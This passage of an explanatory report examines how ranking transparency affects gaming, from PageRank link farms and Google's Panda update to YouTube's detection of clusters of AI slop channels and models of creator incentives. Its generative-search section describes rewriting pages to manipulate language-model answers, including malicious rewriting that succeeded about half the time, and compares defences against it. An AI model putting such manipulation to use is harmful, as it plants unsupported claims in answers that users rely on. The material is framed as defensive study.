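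A proper study would measure how often posts on X asked people to copy the link, both before and after 13 August, and compare the trend with a platform that published nothing. It would still have to separate the effect of publication from those of X's other changes. X raised the weight on likes by about 40 per cent over the following months and extended its trials of new posts to much larger accounts. Narayanan noted that Twitter had cut off most researchers' access to its data just before the 2023 release, so outsiders had little chance to collect the data for that release. He judged it too early to tell whether the release would make gaming easier, and no measured change in creators' behaviour has settled the question since.

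### Google's spam scores in court

Google has argued for secrecy in a US court. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The government then asked him to make Google share its search data with competitors.

In September 2025 Mehta granted part of the request. He ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of the data from its web index and some on how people use its results, but no advertising data. The index data includes a spam score for each page.

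Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the data sharing in the meantime. Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, argued in a sworn statement that fighting spam depends on keeping the methods obscure. She said that if the scores leaked from a competitor, spammers could learn how to get past Google's defences.

Her concern is reasonable, even though a list of scores doesn't reveal the formula. A spammer who had millions of pages with their scores could train a program to imitate Google's filter, then test new pages on his own computer until one passed, without Google seeing the failures. The imitation would become less accurate as Google changed its filter, so an old list would be less useful than a steady supply of new scores.

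Google also had a commercial reason to keep the data from competitors, and the ruling doesn't show how much spam a leak would cause. Mehta had to weigh that risk against the benefit to competition. X's code is open to everyone, but the order limits which companies receive the scores, so the danger depends on how well those companies protect them.

### What to publish and what to keep back

The effect of disclosure can depend on what is disclosed, even when no creator games the ranking. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) studies a platform that steers shoppers towards the more profitable of two products. If shoppers understand how the platform decides which product to show first, they can infer something from the order about which one suits them, which helps some shoppers and harms others. If the platform instead gives that information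 through a separate recommendation, understanding how it chooses the recommendation leaves shoppers no better off than when the algorithm is secret.

The risk of more gaming depends mainly on whether a disclosure shows creators what the platform rewards or lets them check privately whether a trick will work.

| What the platform discloses | What a gamer gains | Likely risk |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | A general direction, which results soon reveal anyway | Low |
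| Signals | A list of actions to encourage or fake | Moderate |
| Weights | Which of those actions to pursue first | Moderate, and lower if the weights change often |
| Spam cut-offs and working filters | A way to test tricks without getting caught | High |
| Data on individual decisions | Examples from which to learn the rule | Varies with the detail and age of the data |
| Access for auditors | Nothing, unless the auditors leak | Low |

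These ratings are judgements based on the arguments above, since nobody has measured the effects separately. The risk of publishing signals and weights also depends on how easily people can fake the actions being counted. Publishing a high weight for likes helps anyone who can buy them. Return visits are harder to fake, so publishing a high weight for them mainly helps creators whose audience already wants to come back.

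Keeping spam filters secret harms honest users. When their posts stop spreading, they can't tell whether a filter caught the posts by mistake or readers lost interest. In 2023 Twitter withheld even the training code for most of the programs that detect rule-breaking tweets, because it feared people would game them. Narayanan called this a significant omission, since platforms increasingly lower the rank of borderline posts without telling anyone.

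X has since found a partial solution. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which reproduces a TechCrunch report, users who have posted at least ten times in a month can download a file listing any labels X put on their account or posts. Users can therefore see how they were labeled without X revealing to everyone how the filter works. A spammer with many accounts could compare the accounts' files, but would learn only slowly and imprecisely from monthly totals.

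Public data can help both defenders and attackers. Researchers used X's public Community Notes ratings to discover that fake accounts could pose as opposing camps, and X added a check in response. An attacker could have discovered this from the same data and kept it secret. Publishing is therefore safer when a platform has people looking for weaknesses and can fix them quickly. Privacy is a further obstacle for a main feed, because the most useful data records what individuals read and liked.

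Auditors can examine private data and filters without making them public. They can also check whether the platform runs the code it publishes, which can't be determined from the code alone. In July 2026, Elon Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to compare X's live system with its public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a review could also cover the spam cut-offs, and spammers would learn nothing from it if the reviewers published only their conclusions.

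## How platforms respond and how gamers adapt

Creators eventually learn what raises a score, even if the platform doesn't publish its rules, and the platform has to respond. It can change the signals it ranks by, remove the accounts that game them, or change the rewards so that gaming brings less benefit. Each response makes some trick harder, and gamers move to the easiest one that still works. A response can be worthwhile without ending gaming if the next trick is harder to carry out or does users less harm. Web search has the longest record of these exchanges.

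### From keywords to link farms

Search engines in the mid-1990s ranked pages largely by the words on them. Keyword stuffing took minutes and cost nothing, and site owners often hid the extra words from visitors by making them the same colour as the background.

Google added a signal that a page's owner didn't directly control, which was links from other people's pages. The formula that its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, developed in the late 1990s gives page *p* a rank of

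$$PR(p)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{q\to p}\frac{PR(q)}{\text{links on } q}$$

where *N* is the number of pages on the web and *d* is usually 0.85. The sum runs over all pages *q* that link to *p*, so a link counts most when it comes from an important page with few other links. In *The PageRank Citation Ranking*, Page, Brin and colleagues argued that this was hard to manipulate, because a commercial site would have to persuade an important page, or a lot of unimportant ones, to link to it.

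The unimportant pages turned out to be the weak point. Every page has a little rank of its own, (1 − *d*)/*N*, even if nobody links to it. A spammer can therefore build a link farm, a group of pages that exist only to link to a target. If 1,000 pages link to the target and it links back to all of them, the formula gives it

$$\frac{1+1000\,d}{1+d}\times\frac{1}{N}\approx\frac{460}{N}$$

which is 460 times the rank of an average page. Ranking by links had made popularity more expensive to fake, but only by the price of a thousand pages that software could generate.

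### Spreading trust from hand-checked sites

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, published in 2004 by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina with Jan Pedersen of Yahoo, proposed a defence on the reasoning that good sites seldom link to spam. Experts check a small set of well-connected sites by hand. Only those sites start with trust, which then passes along links as rank does. A test on 31 million sites started with 178 trusted sites.

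A farm with no links from outside gets no trust, however large it is. If a trusted site links to the target, the farm can pass that trust round in a circle and multiply it by up to 1/(1 − *d*²), or about 3.6. A farm of a million pages can multiply it no more than a single page can, so the spammer now needs links from sites that others trust.

Spammers got these links by posting in blog comments, buying expired web addresses that reputable sites still linked to, and paying for links. In February 2011 the New York Times reported that someone had paid for thousands of links to the retailer J. C. Penney, which ranked first for searches such as "dresses" and "area rugs". The company said it hadn't authorised the links. Google manually lowered the retailer's rank.

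TrustRank underrates good sites that the trusted ones don't link to, such as new sites. A penalty for suspicious links can hurt any site, because site owners don't control who links to them and a spammer can buy bad links for a competitor. Google found this after it introduced such a penalty in 2012, in an update called Penguin. In 2016 it changed Penguin to discount the links instead of demoting the whole site, so spammers who bought links wasted their money and their competitors had less to fear. Similarly, a platform that punishes whoever receives fake likes gives people a reason to buy them for their rivals.

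### Content farms and Panda

Any page published on a site with plenty of good links could benefit from the site's standing. Content farms used this to sell advertising against huge numbers of cheap articles. Demand Media, which owned the advice site eHow, used software to choose topics based on what people searched for and what advertisers would pay. Wired reported in 2009 that the company paid writers about $15 an article and published some 4,000 articles and videos a day. These pages contained the right words and belonged to a well-linked site, so neither keyword filters nor link analysis would catch them.

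Google responded in February 2011 with Panda, an update that noticeably changed the results of 11.8 per cent of US searches. Its engineers had asked people to rate sites on questions such as whether they would trust the site with their credit card, then built a classifier that reproduced those judgements from measurable features. Poor pages could now lower the rank of a whole site, so filling a respected site with thin articles put its good pages' rankings at risk.

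Judging each site as a whole also hurt good writers who shared a site with bad ones. HubPages, which published the work of many independent authors, responded by moving each author to a separate subdomain so that Google could judge them individually. This was probably fairer, but the same move would help a content farm keep its worst pages from lowering the ranking of its best.

Other gamers imitated the signs of quality. In 2023 Futurism found product reviews on Sports Illustrated's website credited to nonexistent writers with AI-generated portraits and made-up biographies. The site had built its reputation over decades. In 2024 Google adopted a rule against outside companies using a site's reputation to rank their own pages.

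*Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, followed 7,392 product-review searches for a year. Google's updates had a noticeable effect on spam, but most of the improvement was short-lived. The researchers also found signs that Google's results improved somewhat over the year, so repeated updates may achieve more than any single one.

### Terminating clusters of channels

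Video platforms have begun to evaluate related channels together, as Panda did with the pages of a site. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system used by an unnamed "major Online Video Platform". Jim Louderback, who writes a newsletter for the online video business, is almost certain that the platform is YouTube.

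Generative AI lets an operator make every video slightly different, so a filter that looks for copies of known spam will miss them. The system looks for related channels instead. One component detects coordination between accounts, another recognises patterns typical of synthetic content, and a language model helps identify new kinds of spam. The signals include upload times, publishing speed, shared infrastructure and similar titles, according to Louderback, in *THE SLOP PURGE HAS ARRIVED.. Don’t Get caught!*

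In six months the system terminated 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels, an average of 2.6 per cluster. If every cluster had at least two channels, at least 40 per cent were pairs, which are much smaller than the word "network" suggests.

Detection of this kind reduces the savings that make mass production profitable, because an operator who wants to hide has to vary his schedules, templates and infrastructure, which takes work. The speed of detection also matters. Suppose a channel costs $20 to set up and earns $5 a day. The operator loses $5 if the channel is terminated after three days, but makes a profit of $130 if it lasts thirty, and he can then start again. The abstract doesn't give the channels' age at termination or the share of spam that the system missed.

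It doesn't give an error rate either. A different version of the abstract, in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Tan and Liu, 2026), reports a false positive rate below 0.05 per cent on 16,250 candidate channels a week, which would mean at most eight honest channels wrongly flagged each week. But this version omits the termination totals and describes an evaluation, so the rate may not apply to the 130,000 channels. The two versions also report different savings in human review, about 83 hours in one and more than 1,100 hours a week in the other.

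A detector with a low false positive rate can still miss most of the spam. *The Synthetic Gap*, a Google paper on a related system called SAFE, acknowledges that signals of coordination "often have recall gaps", meaning that they miss many offenders. SAFE uses AI agents to investigate suspicious clusters much as a human analyst would. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google's SAFE uses 4 AI agents to investigate YouTube slop networks* that the three-page paper contains no test figures.

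Louderback reports Google's claim that it overturned fewer than 1 per cent of the terminations, but objects that this counts only creators who appealed and won. If 4 per cent of the 50,000 clusters were legitimate and a quarter of their owners appealed successfully, the overturn rate would be 1 per cent, but 1,500 legitimate clusters would stay closed. He thinks podcast networks, children's media companies and studios that translate their videos are most at risk, because they too use shared templates and synchronised schedules.

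### Creators who never show their faces

Individual creators have complained as well, especially those who run "faceless" channels, with no presenter on camera. Many slop producers run such channels, but so do people who research, write and narrate their own videos. In July 2025 YouTube widened its rule against repetitious content to cover "inauthentic content". Bennett Santora, whose channel stitches existing footage into invented stories about animals, couldn't tell whether the rule covered him, because every story was different but the format was the same. Another creator, Khrystyian Danylenko, had recently lost a channel and thought YouTube should have cut off the channel's advertising income instead. He still expected the rule to encourage more original work. YouTube didn't say how many channels it had closed, according to Digiday's *YouTube’s AI slop crackdown has creators concerned,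 marketers cheering*.

In January 2026 YouTube terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that faceless creators whose work is entirely human-made believe the recommendation algorithm now favours on-camera hosts. If it does, their complaint is fair, because those who value their privacy would have to give it up or lose their audience. The preference also wouldn't stop slop for long, since slop producers can generate a presenter.

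YouTube has also asked viewers to help identify slop. On 17 March 2026, some began to see the question "Does this feel like AI slop?", with answers from "not at all" to "extremely", according to Daily Dot's *YouTube’s new prompt asking “does this feel like AI slop?” raises questions* (2026). Their answers show an opinion that clicks and watch time can't reveal, but viewers can judge only whether a video resembles slop. If a tenth of videos are slop, and viewers recognise 80 per cent of those but mistake 10 per cent of the others for slop, they wrongly flag nine videos for every eight they flag correctly. Asking more viewers reduces random mistakes, but it doesn't correct mistakes that viewers share, such as believing that flat narration over stock footage must come from a machine.

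Some viewers suspected that YouTube wanted free training data for its own AI. The survey doesn't establish that, but anyone with such ratings could train a video generator to avoid whatever viewers recognise as slop. Its videos would then score better without becoming more useful.

YouTube's later measures targeted creators' income. In July 2026 it barred channels from earning advertising money if they posted large amounts of repetitive low-quality video, emotionally manipulative video, or video in which AI characters discuss sensitive subjects, according to TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則* (2026). A creator wrongly barred from ad income still keeps his channel and subscribers. But the rule does little to stop operators who earn money elsewhere. Santora, for example, makes much of his income from affiliate links, which pay him when viewers buy something.

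YouTube still doesn't find everything itself. In September it acted against accounts that Semafor had named a few days earlier in a report on "ghost creators" (Tani and Massara, 2026, *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'*).

### Why effort fades when a platform learns slowly

All these measures deal with creators who already produce poor content. A platform might do better to change the incentives that lead them to produce it. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, FORC 2026) studies creators who keep publishing while the platform learns whom to recommend.

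In each round, the platform assigns a user to a creator based on past items, before it knows anything about the new ones. The chosen creator receives a payoff of 1, but each creator's effort on an item lowers that creator's own payoff, whether or not they are chosen. Good work therefore benefits a creator only later, by improving their record.

Standard learning algorithms gradually shift recommendations towards creators with better records. They usually give each new observation less influence as evidence accumulates. That makes sense if creators' quality is fixed, but it means that a creator's latest item has less and less effect on their future recommendations.

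The effect on effort follows from a short calculation. Let a creator's cost be the square of his effort *e*, and let next round's earnings be worth 0.9 of this round's. If the algorithm's learning rate is *η*, an effort of *e* raises his chance of a recommendation in each later round by at most *ηe*. All later rounds together are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 times one round today, so

$$e^2\le 9\,\eta\,e \quad\Rightarrow\quad e\le 9\,\eta$$

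With a typical learning rate of 1/√*t* in round *t*, creators' effort can't exceed 0.9 in round 100, 0.09 in round 10,000 or 0.009 in round 1,000,000. A faster learning rate could raise this limit, but Hu and colleagues warn that the game may then have no simple equilibrium in which all creators behave alike.

They propose that the platform instead set a minimum quality and permanently stop recommending any creator who falls below it. In this example with *P* creators, the minimum must stay below √(0.9/*P*), which is 0.3 for ten creators. At exactly 0.3, each creator earns an average of 0.1 a round and spends 0.09 on effort. Making no effort for one round saves 0.09 but gives up a profit of 0.01 in every later round, which is also worth 0.09 today. With a slightly lower minimum, creators prefer to keep working, and their effort no longer fades.

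The platform has little room for error in setting the minimum. At 0.31, a creator's profit would fall to about 0.004 a round, and he would rather coast and accept the ban. The minimum also has to fall as more creators divide the audience, to about 0.095 with a hundred creators. Hu and colleagues partly solve this with a more elaborate rule that gives each creator a separate standard and part of the audience, so that creators specialise instead of competing for the same users.

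The rule also requires the platform to observe the quality of every item, including those it didn't recommend. Hu and colleagues leave open how to punish creators when the platform can judge only the items that users saw. A permanent ban is especially harsh if the measurements contain errors. If the platform misjudged one good item in a thousand, a creator who published one good item a day would have a 31 per cent chance of being banned within a year. Banning creators only after several strikes, or suspending them temporarily, would protect honest creators better but would also make coasting safer.

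In the model, effort always produces quality, so tricks are left out. If a platform enforced the minimum with an engagement score, creators could meet it by gaming the score.

### Entry fees and audience thresholds

A platform could also charge creators to take part and return the money as prizes. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) gives an example with three creators who can each produce quality between 0 and 1 at a cost equal to the quality. Originally, the best two earn 0.5 each and the third earns nothing. The platform then charges each creator 0.5 and pays prizes of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5.

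| | Prizes after subtracting the fee | Average quality | Expected quality of the best item |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Fee of 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The best item improves because the winner now takes everything, but average quality (calculated here from the paper's formulas) stays the same. The fee lets the platform increase the top prize without reducing the others. The fee doesn't deter anyone in this example, since even the creator of a worthless item gets the 0.5 back. A slop producer would only need enough cash to cover the fee until the platform paid out.

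A nonrefundable fee deters some creators. In a simulation with 30 creators who shared rewards in proportion to quality, such a fee drove out the lowest-quality ones first. Total quality fell, but measures that give more weight to the best items rose at first, then fell when the fee became too high. Zhu and colleagues assume that the platform can observe quality. In practice, a fee would exclude people who can't afford it, some of whom may be good creators, and a profitable spammer could pay it as a business expense.

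A platform can exclude weak creators without charging them by giving them no audience. In Chen and colleagues' model of an advertising-funded platform, the most profitable algorithm gives no attention to creators below an ability threshold and a substantial audience to those just above it. A weak creator with a small audience would put in so little effort that nobody would benefit from watching. Above the threshold, exposure depends on the quality of what creators produce, so they have a reason to keep working.

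The threshold maximises the platform's profit, and it can exclude creators whom viewers would value. Niche subjects suffer most because their audiences are small. The threshold is even higher when the platform doesn't know creators' abilities or how much viewers value quality, and whole categories can disappear. A real platform would also have to find out whether a newcomer was good enough, so it would again face the problem of testing new work on a limited audience.

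### Rewarding facts in generative search

In generative search, a penalty on optimised pages also hurts good pages that share their features. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, model this difficulty. The engine chooses how strongly to penalise signs of optimisation, and its best penalty is

$$\alpha^{*}=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{B-K\rho}{Q+\gamma}\right\}$$

*B* measures how much a penalty reduces the manipulators' citations, *ρ* is the correlation between quality and optimisation, and *K* combines several constants that determine how much a penalty harms good pages. The denominator limits how large a penalty is worthwhile. With invented values of 0.3 for *B*, 0.5 for *K* and 1 for the denominator, the best penalty is 0.3 when *ρ* is 0, 0.1 when *ρ* is 0.4, and zero when *ρ* is 0.6 or more.

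A weak defence may do harm even if the ranking still favours good pages because better authors optimise more. Xu and colleagues found that repeated rewriting introduced unsupported claims. In their simulation of shopping searches, five rounds of rewriting made both the pages and the engine's answers worse, even though the engine's language model received a warning about manipulation.

One proposal gives page authors credit for making supported facts clearer. The engine compares a rewritten page with its earlier version and counts the facts that appear in both but are easier to find in the new one. For example, a page about earphones earns credit for clarifying the eight-hour battery, sweat resistance and weight of each bud, but none for adding "industry-leading". The engine subtracts this credit from the page's suspicion score and places less suspicious pages earlier in the material it gives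 to the language model.

The table compares this with three simpler defences on the shopping searches. A language model assigned the scores in the last two columns, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Optimised pages' visibility removed | Their visibility compared with no rewriting | Page quality | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning the model | 2.7% | −2.0% | 0.724 | 0.506 |
| Removing suspicious pages | 50.2% | −50.8% | 0.741 | 0.515 |
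| Deleting suspicious phrases | −1.0% | 0.0% | 0.726 | 0.515 |
| Credit for supported facts | 14.4% | +2.2% | 0.760 | 0.520 |

Xu and colleagues judge each defence mainly by the sum of the first two columns, which is highest for their own. That sum is misleading because, by their definitions, it can be clearly positive only if rewriting would have gained visibility without the defence. Their figures imply a gain of about 19 per cent under the credit system and almost none under the others. A defence that leaves authors with nothing to gain from rewriting therefore scores about zero, however good it is. The quality scores are better evidence, and they slightly favour the credit system.

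The proposal withstood some attempts to game it. When the researchers told the simulated authors about the rule, the combined score fell but stayed well above the score for the warning alone. When the researchers removed the suspicion penalty, the simulated authors exploited the credit. In another test, the simulated authors could create outside pages to support invented claims, and many of those claims escaped detection if the engine accepted such pages as evidence. The engine therefore checks only the earlier version of the page. A patient manipulator could still put false claims in that version and make them more prominent later. New pages earn no credit because they have no earlier version.

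Li and colleagues, who measured the success of malicious rewriting, also propose a defence. They train a reranker to place original pages above their rewritten versions, and they give the answering model written advice on which sources to use. This cut the attacks' success rate from about 50 to about 6 per cent, while the engine kept using 94 per cent of the harmless evidence. But the training treats every rewritten page as an attack, even when its facts are unchanged, so an honest author who rewrote her page to make it clearer could lose rank.

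### What each response needs to observe

The responses differ in the information they require and in who suffers when that information is wrong.

| Response | What the platform must observe | Whom it may wrongly punish | How a gamer could adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading trust through links | Links, and a few sites that are certainly good | Good sites that trusted ones don't link to | Buy links from trusted sites |
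| Judging sites or channels as a group | Which ones belong together | Good writers on weak sites, studios with several channels | Split up the operation |
| Surveying viewers | Honest and informed opinions | People whose style resembles AI | Hide the recognisable signs |
| Withholding advertising income | Which channels break the rules | Makers of series with a fixed format | Earn from affiliate links |
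| Banning creators for low quality | The quality of every item | Good creators after one wrong measurement | Fake whatever the platform measures |
| Charging entry fees | Payments, and quality if it awards prizes | Good creators without money | Treat the fee as an expense |
| Setting an audience threshold | Creators' ability and the quality of their work | Beginners and niche creators | Imitate the signs of ability |
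| Crediting supported facts | Earlier versions of a page | Authors of new pages | Plant false claims early |

The incentive schemes are the most promising response because they reward better work instead of only removing bad work. They are also the most demanding, since bans for low quality, prizes and thresholds all require a measure of quality that creators can't easily fake. A platform with such a measure could rank by it directly and would have much less gaming to deal with. Detecting coordinated accounts is more practical against mass production because the platform doesn't have to decide whether a video is good. But the platform can't distinguish a mass producer of poor videos from an efficient studio without some judgement of what they make.

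When the evidence is uncertain, a platform can choose a milder penalty. Suppose that closing an honest channel does 20 times as much harm as leaving a slop channel open. The platform is justified in closing a channel only if it is more than 95 per cent sure that the channel is slop. If temporarily keeping an honest channel out of recommendations does only twice as much harm as continuing to recommend a slop channel, being 67 per cent sure is enough to justify doing so.
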